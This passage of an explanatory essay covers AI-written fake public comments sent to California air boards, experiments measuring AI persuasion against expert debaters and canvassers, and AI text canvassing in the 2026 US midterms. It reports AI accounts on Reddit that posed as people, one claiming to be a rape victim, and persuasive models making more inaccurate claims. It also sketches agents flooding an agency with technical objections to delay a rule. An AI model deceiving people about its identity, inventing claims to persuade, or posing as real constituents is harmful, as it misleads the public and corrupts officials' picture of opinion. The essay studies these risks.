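Sending only 85 emails, compared with 20,000 at South Coast, may have helped avoid suspicion. The volume at South Coast made the staff suspicious. A board member who hears from a few dozen apparent residents on a technical subject has less reason to doubt them, and might give each email more weight. Emails sent straight to board members also escape the scrutiny that comments in a public file receive, because neither the people named as senders nor the other side can see them. These emails came to light only through a records request.

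Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Bay Area Council, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not say what the money was for when asked. The emails were public by March 2026, before that quarter began, so the payment is better evidence that Chevron backed the council's later campaign against the rule than that it paid for the emails.

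In November 2026 the board voted 16 to 1 to keep the rule, but moved the start date from January 2027 to January 2028 and added exemptions for low-income owners and for homes where installation is difficult. As many as half of owners who replace a water heater could avoid the electric version, and staff estimated that the exemptions could eliminate roughly half of the planned cut in pollution, according to Reyes-Velarde's *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters*. The board's chair, Lynda Hopkins, said the amended rule answered the questions about cost that members had raised in May (Bay Area Air District, *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments*, 2026).

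The forged emails probably had little to do with this outcome. By May the board knew that some of them were false, and landlords' groups were making the cost argument in their own names. Some of the exemptions also resembled what environmental groups had asked for. Still, a delay to consider costs further is close to what the emails requested, and members may have absorbed the idea before they learned where it came from.

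The rule's supporters also cited numbers. Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) credits the result to 9,394 petition signatures, 1,262 personalised messages, 10,000 phone calls and 146 people who attended in person. These numbers also depend on the size of a mailing list and on staff who can organise a campaign, and like the CiviClick total, they do not measure what the region's residents think on average. The difference is that people chose to act, and everyone could see which organisation had asked them to. The in-person attendance is the hardest to fake and probably the best sign of strong feeling.

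### The investigations so far

In February 2026, environmental groups asked prosecutors to investigate the South Coast emails, and in March the Bay Area emails as well. Twenty-two state and local officials then made both requests to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). They wanted to know who paid, whose identities the campaigns had used, and whether anyone had broken the law.

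Takemura reports that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March. On 1 April the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) was still calling for one, and it is unclear whether any prosecutor has acted since. South Coast's staff said in March that they were considering a more aggressive check of the emails. A bill in the state senate, SB 1159, would establish that an AI system is not a "person" under the laws on public participation, but it would not by itself stop a company from sending a letter in a real person's name.

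The net neutrality investigation took about four years, and James could legally demand companies' records. A journalist or small agency usually has only the names on the letters. If 167 of 172 people don't answer, as at South Coast, the investigator learns very little, and the decision has already taken effect.

Officials elsewhere report similar problems. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent through CiviClick, and found that the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. Officials in Ohio and other states have received large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

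### AI letters to state legislators

In 2017 the fakes were easy to recognise because so many were identical. Kreps and Kriner tested whether language models remove that clue. In 2020 they asked undergraduates to write left-wing and right-wing letters to state legislators on each of six subjects: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health care and education. They gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, and had it write new ones on the same subjects. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators, or four to five each.

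The researchers counted replies, assuming that a busy office ignores a letter that looks automatic or makes no sense. Legislators answered the AI letters less often than the student letters, but only by about 2 percentage points overall. Reply rates were almost the same on gun control and health care. The AI letters did slightly better on education, though the difference could be due to chance, and worse on policing, taxes and reproductive rights, by about 4 points at most.

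Some legislators noticed mistakes in the AI letters. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, and another began as a hunter's letter but became inconsistent about which side it supported. Kreps and Kriner thought a campaign would need a person to remove such errors, which would defeat the purpose of automating it. That was a reasonable point about GPT-3, but models in 2026 make far fewer such mistakes, and a second agent could check the first one's work.

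The experiment shows less than its headlines suggest, because the researchers counted replies and did not measure whether legislators changed their views or votes. A reply suggests only that someone in the office took the letter for a real one, and it may be a standard text that an assistant sends to everybody. The student letters were also artificial, since the students wrote for whichever side the researchers assigned them, so the experiment compared replies to two kinds of invented constituent, and legislators answered both.

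It also didn't test a large volume of letters. An office that receives five unusual letters in a few weeks may answer them all, while one that receives 5,000 will probably ask questions. The result does suggest that an investigator can no longer rely on the wording to spot a fake campaign. If a campaign used different text in every letter and took its names from a stolen list, the remaining evidence would be payment records and the people named, most of whom don't reply when contacted.

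### Whether officials count comments at all

There is a good legal answer to much of this worry, because the law does not require US federal agencies to count public comments or follow the majority. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs their rulemaking, requires an agency to let people submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider what is relevant and explain the basis of the final rule. Courts also expect the agency to respond to significant comments. One letter from an engineer who has found an error in the agency's figures can therefore matter more legally than a million letters that only express opposition.

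If agencies worked entirely in this way, the number of commenters would not matter, and nobody would gain anything by inventing more of them. The net neutrality case is fairly good evidence for this view, since the FCC repealed the rules although millions of comments, real and fake, opposed the repeal. But it is only one case, and the commissioners may have decided on the repeal before the comments arrived.

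The legal answer applies less well to the South Coast board, because the federal Act does not cover a regional body of this kind and the board's elected and appointed members think about what residents want. Responding to voters is part of a politician's job, so one who reads 20,000 emails as a sign of voter anger isn't misusing the process. The mistake is to treat bulk emails as good evidence of that anger. A board that rejects a proposal also has no new rule to defend in court, so it has less need to justify its reasons. Bulk comments are therefore most likely to matter before elected bodies, on close votes and when the aim is to block a proposal.

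Even an agency that ignores totals has to deal with the volume. If reading one email takes three minutes, 20,000 of them take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Software can group identical letters, which made the 2017 comments less of a burden than the same number of different letters would have been. Letters that all differ are harder to group, and any of them might contain a point that the agency must answer. The duty to respond to arguments protects agencies from fake crowds, but it also exposes them to large numbers of plausible objections. Someone who wanted to delay a proposal could have AI agents write hundreds of technical complaints about it, each with its own references, and the agency would have to check them before dismissing them as empty.

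This probably has a limit, because there are only so many points to make about a water heater. AI agents that share a model would soon run out of new ones, as they did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. After the first hundred or so complaints, most would repeat earlier ones in other words, and an agency with its own AI tools could sort them. Small councils without such tools would struggle for longer.

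A flood of comments like this can happen without fraud. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a person register an objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. Each objection comes from a real person who chose to object, but that one choice produces comments on hundreds of projects whose details the person has never read. If each resident had an assistant that did this for every subject they cared about, the balance between the two sides might stay the same while the number of comments to read grew enormously.

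Fake comments also reduce the value of real ones. At least two of the five people who answered South Coast's staff had meant what they sent, and many who came to the meeting shared their concerns. In the Los Angeles Times article, Plummer said that CiviClick's role cast doubt on the validity of the opposition as a whole. Opponents of any future rule can expect the same response, even if their letters are genuine.

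Kreps and Kriner expect officials to rely less on letters and more on opinion polls and town meetings. A poll measures public opinion much better, since the pollster chooses whom to ask and a campaign can't add names to the sample. But polls cost money, and few councils would commission one about night flights or water heaters. Without a poll, officials who distrust their mail will depend more on the people they meet. This hurts the nurse more than the airline owner, because he can afford a lobbyist and she has to work on the day of the hearing.

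## What one AI conversation can change: the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026

Paid-for letters may sway an official without changing any resident's opinion. The airline owner could also try to change residents' opinions by having his agents chat with them one at a time and answer their objections to night flights. How much his money helps him there depends on how much more persuasive an agent becomes with extra computation. If an agent that cost ten times as much to run were ten times as persuasive, a rich sponsor could always out-argue a poor one.

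Several large experiments have measured how much one AI conversation changes people's views. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The *persuasion effect* is the shift in average agreement compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Everyone may have moved a little, so an effect of 10 points doesn't mean that one participant in ten changed sides.

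### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the work, is at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

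In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten positions on British policy and then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader. Software assigned partners at random, and nobody told participants whether theirs was an AI or a human. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. Half of the persuasive conversations lasted longer than 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue mainly by giving information.

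The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They began with 132 ordinary Prolific workers, then recruited 87 people from the top tenth of a three-week tournament in which 1,154 workers had competed at the same task. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions they would argue for and had three weeks to prepare. The last group was 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best four persuaders in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned about £8 per conversation, depending on how close they came to the AI's effect.

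| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
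| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 16 paid hours in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI led on all ten policy positions. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, the best had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group.

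A 14-minute conversation with a canvasser paid £140 an hour costs about £33, and it moved people about half as far as a conversation with a model that any customer can rent. Hiring talented persuaders therefore gives less of an advantage than it used to, at least in text conversations with strangers. The owner and the nurse can now both use a model that is more persuasive than a world champion, whereas the owner could once hire a better persuader than the nurse could afford.

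Coaching made little difference to this. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasion effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

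### More claims in the same time

Before coaching, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this difference explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to replies of about 51 words that arrived after about 92 seconds. The restricted AI did about as well as the coached debaters (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points, although their conversations lasted about the same number of turns.

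The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is the main reason for the drop in persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion effect. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on argument strength and on how much they learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much.

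These figures allow a rough estimate of what extra claims are worth. Going from 12 claims to 37 is a little more than one and a half doublings:

log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.62 doublings

4.2 points ÷ 1.62 doublings ≈ 2.6 points per doubling

Hackenburg and colleagues did not make this estimate, which assumes that claims explain the whole gap and that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount. Under those assumptions, going from 12 claims to 24 adds 2.6 points, the next 2.6 points take another 24 claims, and the 2.6 points after that take another 48. The statistical uncertainty in the 4.2-point gap alone means that each doubling could add anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 points.

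The debaters' results suggest a gain of less than 2.6 points per doubling of claims. If coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation and this was a 54% increase, the debaters made about 3 claims before it and 4.6 after. The AI made 37 claims, which is three doublings more, and led by 4.1 points, or about 1.4 points per doubling. The tie between the debaters and the restricted AI is also hard to explain by claims alone. At 2.6 points per doubling, the restricted AI's 12 claims should have put it more than 3 points ahead. Either the debaters' words persuaded people in ways that counting claims doesn't capture, or short, slow messages also hurt the AI in other ways.

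The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer, as a real campaigner could. A canvasser with prepared text would probably close some of the gap, and one who pasted in an AI's replies could close all of it.

Tripling the claims raised the persuasion effect from about 9.7 to about 13.9 points, which corresponds in the contest formula to an r of about 0.3 for extra material aimed at the same person. The owner could instead spend his money on talking to more people. Suppose his agents talk with one resident in ten and move each by 13 points, which moves average opinion in the city by 1.3 points. Doubling the claims in every conversation would add about a quarter of a point. Talking to twice as many residents would add another 1.3 points, if he could find that many more who were willing to talk.

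### What a larger model adds

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), tested other uses of computation. It had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Models trained with ten times as much computation were 1.59 points more persuasive on average, or about half a point per doubling. Among the commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable gain from size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed to be equally large, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because of post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. They estimated that a hundredfold increase in training computation would add less than that.

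The researchers also tried spending more on each conversation. At every turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, a second model predicted which would change the participant's mind most, and the participant saw only that one. This added 2.32 points for two openly available models but only 0.63 for commercial ones. A sponsor who already uses a good commercial model would therefore pay for at least twelve times as much writing to gain less than one point. The researchers suggest that commercial models may produce similar replies, which leaves the second model little to choose from.

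Some of the larger gains cost almost nothing. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible, and anyone can copy that instruction. Tailoring arguments to what the researchers knew about each participant added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that the best combination of the methods they tested would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who disagreed at the start, they estimated that the best combination would have an effect of 26.5 points.

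The nurse could get most of that effect with a good laptop. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on one, moved opinions by about 6 points on its own and about 9 when a second model chose its replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. A company can afford to collect that many, while a residents' group would need someone to publish the results. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most transcripts of the later experiments with experts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

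The evidence is mixed on how much conversation itself adds. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two US studies that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger British study could detect smaller differences, and it also found that tailoring adds little. But if Argyle and colleagues are right about interaction, a leaflet would persuade nearly as well as an agent, and extra computation per resident would add even less.

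### Accuracy

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate. Whatever made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, a later version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

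Inaccurate claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. Telling one model to invent information raised its share of inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive. More likely, a model pressed for many claims runs out of good ones and turns to doubtful ones. In the later study, whether participants felt that a partner had lied to them had almost no relation to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

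If the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, a careless campaign has an advantage over one that uses only claims it can verify. A side with many checkable arguments may also have an advantage over a side with one good argument. That could hurt moral positions, such as the view that a farming practice is cruel, because they depend partly on judgements that fact-checking cannot settle. The 2025 study is weak evidence for this, since models that tried to reframe an issue in moral terms were less persuasive than models told only to be persuasive.

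### From opinions to votes, signatures and donations

Opinions about a famous politician seem harder to move than opinions about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations increased support for the AI's candidate by 2 or 3 points, more than political advertising usually achieves. The effect was above 10 points in a similar experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

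Voters in the presidential race already knew a great deal about both candidates, while many in Massachusetts had probably thought little about psychedelics. A ban on night flights at a city airport is more like the psychedelics ballot measure, so a sponsor's money might have more influence there than in a presidential race.

Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote. About one in 25 changed their answer in the United States, and about one in ten did in the Canadian and Polish experiments, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), which quotes David Rand, one of the senior researchers. Rand added that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

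In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether conversations also change what people do. They had AI models talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to another website, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive messages from the organisation. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

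The number of claims mattered much less here. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had disagreed, while signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, but the first experiment had only 15 combinations of model and method, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

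A sponsor who wants to look popular may therefore not need false names. If 20,000 residents each talked to an agent for seven minutes and responded as these participants did, about 2,600 to 3,900 more of them would sign. They would be real people who had agreed to sign, so an official who checked the names would find nothing wrong. But the number of signatures would still depend on who could pay for 20,000 conversations, as it did with CiviClick's emails in Southern California.

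The fourth experiment in the study of expert persuaders measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, and a smaller part from more people giving.

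Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. This is a fair criticism of the headline figure, because people often give away part of a small windfall without much thought, whereas a street canvasser usually asks for a monthly payment from a bank account. The criticism applies even more to large political gifts. But the experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale.

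### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after about four and a half months. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence than the original comparisons.

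Most of the loss in persuasive effect probably happens early. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. At that rate, almost nothing would have been left after ten months, but about a seventh remained in the ten-month study. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

If persuasion fades this quickly, the elites in Kunievsky's model would have to pay repeatedly to keep a majority locked. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of several conversations with the same person add up. If they added up fully, a 13-point shift that remained ten months later would take about seven conversations, or more than an hour and a half of a resident's time.

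Campaigns can respond by waiting until just before the decision. Suppose the council holds a referendum on night flights, and the owner wants 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes each in the final week. That would take more than 23,000 hours, or about 580 canvassers working full time. He would struggle to find and train that many people for one week, but he could run that many agents as easily as ten. Agents may therefore help a rich campaign most at the end, when a volunteer group has the least time to respond.

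### Paid participants and real residents

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid for it. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for an average of seven, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But they had already sat down to do a study, whereas a resident who gets a message about night flights while cooking dinner can ignore it. Only real campaigns can show how many people would answer.

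Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy but getting their attention is hard. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If k in Kunievsky's model fell in the same proportion, from 100 to between 48 and 75, the initial support an elite needs to win would fall from 40% to between about 36% and 38%. The drop would be much larger if persuasion became almost free.

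Linch puts today's AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and shaping what a whole society discusses, mainly because he sees much less effect in the world than the experiments would suggest. He also describes a test outside a paid survey, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's human users. Some did so by lying about who they were, including one that claimed to be a rape victim. Forum users wanted to hear counterarguments, so the test provides little evidence about how well AI can find a willing audience.

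Knowing that the persuader is an AI doesn't seem to protect people much. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, but it still changed their views. Suspicion about its motives may matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants discussed common misconceptions about economics with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when it seemed politically biased. An agent that admits to working for an airline could face the same problem, which gives its owner a reason to hide who is paying.

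The experiments also tested text conversations between strangers. A neighbour whom residents have known for twenty years may be more persuasive than any debater, which would give the nurse an advantage over the owner. Only one side argued its case in each conversation, whereas in a real campaign a resident might hear from the owner's agents on Monday and the nurse's on Tuesday. The experiments don't show whether the two would cancel out, or whether the side that made more claims or spoke last would win.

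### Who gains from cheap persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways these results could concentrate influence. Large companies, political campaigns and governments could use AI in place of the professional persuaders they now employ, and so get more for what they already spend. The companies that build the models could also gain influence, even if everyone had equal access to the models, because they decide which positions a model will argue for.

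They also describe the opposite possibility, that persuasion could become so cheap that small charities and local campaigners can compete with much richer rivals. Citizens might also become better informed if the AI's claims were more accurate than the advertising and slogans they replaced.

The experiments give some support to the hopeful reading where the quality of a single conversation is concerned. Using a larger model, generating more replies to choose from and making more claims all bring diminishing returns, and the most useful instruction is free. Cheap AI may be especially useful to people with unpopular views, because it beat human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who leaned against the position and by 3.7 among those who leaned towards it. For example, campaigners against a farming practice that four fifths of the public accept would mostly be talking to people who disagree.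 People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

Money is more likely to concentrate influence through the number of conversations it buys. A sponsor with more money can reach more people and, because the persuasive effects fade, reach them again. The researchers in these experiments paid participants for their time, but a campaign would have to buy attention through advertising, phone lists or the platforms where people already talk. If rich campaigns bid against one another for that attention, its price would rise, and a local group with an equally persuasive agent might not be able to afford an audience.

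The power of the companies that build the models is harder to judge, because none of these experiments compared a model that refuses to argue for a position with one that doesn't. Refusals by the best commercial models would matter less if small open models remained nearly as persuasive. The Llama result suggests they could, but it compared a retrained small model with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and commercial models have improved a great deal since then.

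## AI text messages and large donors in the 2026 US midterm elections

Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid, so the results could not show how many people would answer an agent that contacted them uninvited. The US midterm elections of November 2026, which decided the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, offer some evidence. Campaigns used AI agents to text millions of voters, and roughly one text in a hundred led to a conversation. In the same elections a few rich donors and industry groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and many of the candidates they supported in close races lost.

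### How AI text canvassing works

A campaign usually hires a vendor, such as Convos or Vector Political, and gives it candidate biographies, policy positions and event details. The vendor loads this material into an AI agent, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The agent also gets instructions on how to engage voters and, in some campaigns, tries to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

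Voters then get a short text that introduces the campaign and asks a question. Convos's agent sends this text itself, but Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, says a person writes and sends it in almost all cases, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). If the voter replies, the agent takes over. Tom Carroll, Convos's chief executive, says its agent answers within 30 seconds in any language.

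Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message, labeled as coming from a virtual assistant, offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Carroll says this assistant drew only on data from Defend Our Courts, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). This limit should make false claims less likely. Such claims are the main worry of Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win runs texting for progressive groups without such agents. The limit may also make the agent less persuasive, since the models in the experiments were most persuasive when they made dozens of claims.

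The agent keeps a transcript of every conversation, and a language model can summarise thousands of them for the campaign. Jackson and Martin (2024) interviewed campaign professionals for *Forget Deepfakes* and concluded that listening to voters might be a more important use of AI than writing messages to them. One candidate, Shamaine Daniels, had used an AI phone caller named Ashley. Daniels said that a two-question poll would have cost her $15,000 in 2023, and that Ashley cost much less and could ask open-ended questions. The lower cost could help a poor campaign more than a rich one, which can already pay for polls. But only a small, self-selected group replies to a campaign's texts, so their answers are a poor guide to what other voters think.

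Few states require campaigns to disclose that an AI agent is writing. California and North Dakota require it in the first message, and New Jersey was considering a rule in July 2026. Other states have general chatbot laws written for businesses. Maine's covers consumer transactions, and Utah's requires disclosure in an ordinary transaction only if the consumer clearly asks, according to Mondaq's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency To Risk Management*. These two laws probably do not cover political texts.

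Convos encourages its clients to disclose anyway, and says that some voters talk for longer when they know they are texting an AI. Disclosure also doesn't seem to weaken persuasion much, judging by experiments in which participants knew they were talking to an AI. But it doesn't tell voters who is paying, which they may care about more. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day, told KERA News that even if an AI gave her good information, she would have no idea who was behind it.

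### How many voters reply

By late October 2026, Vector Political had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News. That is about 1.2 conversations per hundred texts. In Wisconsin, more than 1.1 million people received texts about Taylor, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, gave KERA News a higher figure, saying that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By his numbers, 0.5% to 2% of everyone who receives a text has one of these longer exchanges. So the company's "conversations" are probably the longer exchanges, and many of the other replies may be a single word or a request to stop. All these numbers come from companies that sell the service or groups that bought it, and nobody independent has checked them.

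In the British experiments, a conversation with an AI moved average agreement by 12.9 points at once and 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. Spread over everyone who got a text, those effects are much smaller:

35,000 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 1.2%

12.9 points × 1.2% ≈ 0.15 points at once

1.9 points × 1.2% ≈ 0.02 points months later

The calculation assumes that each text went to a different person, that voters who replied were as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that everyone else's opinion stayed the same. Some of these assumptions could make the estimate too low. If each voter received three texts, for example, the 3 million texts would have reached only a million people and the immediate effect would be about 0.45 points.

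Other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. The 12.9-point effect is for policy positions, while conversations about Harris and Trump moved support by only 2 or 3 points. With an effect that small, the average shift among everyone who got a text would be about 0.03 points, even immediately after the conversations. Voters who answer a campaign's texts may also have firmer views than the average study participant.

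In the US presidential experiment, about one participant in 25 changed how they planned to vote. If texting had the same effect, Vector Political's conversations would have changed about 1,400 people's plans across all its clients. The figure for Wisconsin would be about 400, and Taylor won easily there. The effect would also be small in a smaller electorate, since texting 10,000 voters in a council ward would produce about 120 conversations and change about five votes.

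Texting may do more to get supporters to vote. The petition experiments found that agents mostly prompted people who already agreed, and raised the share who signed by 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points. At that rate, 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts would add between 4,500 and 6,900 voters. That estimate is optimistic, because voting takes longer than signing an online petition.

The number of agents doesn't limit this kind of texting campaign. If the airline owner texted a million residents about night flights, about 12,000 would talk to his agents. AI agents can each hold thousands of conversations a day, so a few could handle them all and the rest of his million agents would have nobody to talk to. The nurse's group could afford enough agents too, though it might struggle to pay for a million texts.

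Sending more texts can also make later ones less effective. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Apple now lets people filter such messages out of their main inbox. Each campaign's texts can also make voters less likely to answer other senders, including a residents' group that texts only once.

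Some campaigns with little money have used AI chatbots to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, did so even though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI." An agent that reaches a few hundred more people may be useful to a candidate who can't recruit enough volunteers. Experts told KERA News that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, but nobody has published a count of the campaigns that use it.

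### What it costs to persuade a voter

Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, tried to include the cost of getting a voter's attention. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people saw them. The researchers then used simulations to estimate what it would cost a campaign to reach people, and arrived at the figures Simon cites, $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI and $100 for conventional methods.

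At those prices, a donor who spends a million dollars can persuade 10,000 voters by conventional means or roughly 13,500 to 21,000 with AI. But a donor with ten times as much money still persuades about ten times as many people, and if the price falls for everyone, each donor's share in the contest formula stays the same. Chen and colleagues also concluded that conventional campaigning was much easier to expand, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot.

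A rough calculation from the texting figures gives a similar cost. The published accounts give no prices, but suppose a text costs 3 cents. At 1.2 conversations per hundred texts, each conversation costs about $2.60. If one conversation in 25 changes a vote, each changed vote costs about $64. Nearly all of that pays for texts that don't start a conversation, so a cheaper model would hardly lower the cost. A model twice as persuasive would halve the cost per changed vote, and halving the reply rate would double it.

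These costs assume that people vote soon afterwards. If the effect faded as it did in the British follow-up, each lasting change would cost about seven times as much.

### Who spent the money

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit. In 2024 he spent nearly $300 million supporting Republican campaigns, according to ABC News' *A group funded by Elon Musk is behind deceptive ads*. Democrats won control of Congress in 2026, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). If most of Musk's money again went to Republicans, it did not preserve their majorities, but it might have saved some seats.

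Several industry groups spent through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Fairshake represents the cryptocurrency industry. Leading the Future supports light federal regulation of AI. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

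| Spender | Reported spending | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | Democrats won control of Congress |
| Fairshake (cryptocurrency) | $166 million | Its side lost the Ohio Senate race and won the one in Nebraska |
| Public First (stricter AI rules) | More than $63 million | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Leading the Future (lighter AI rules) | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided |

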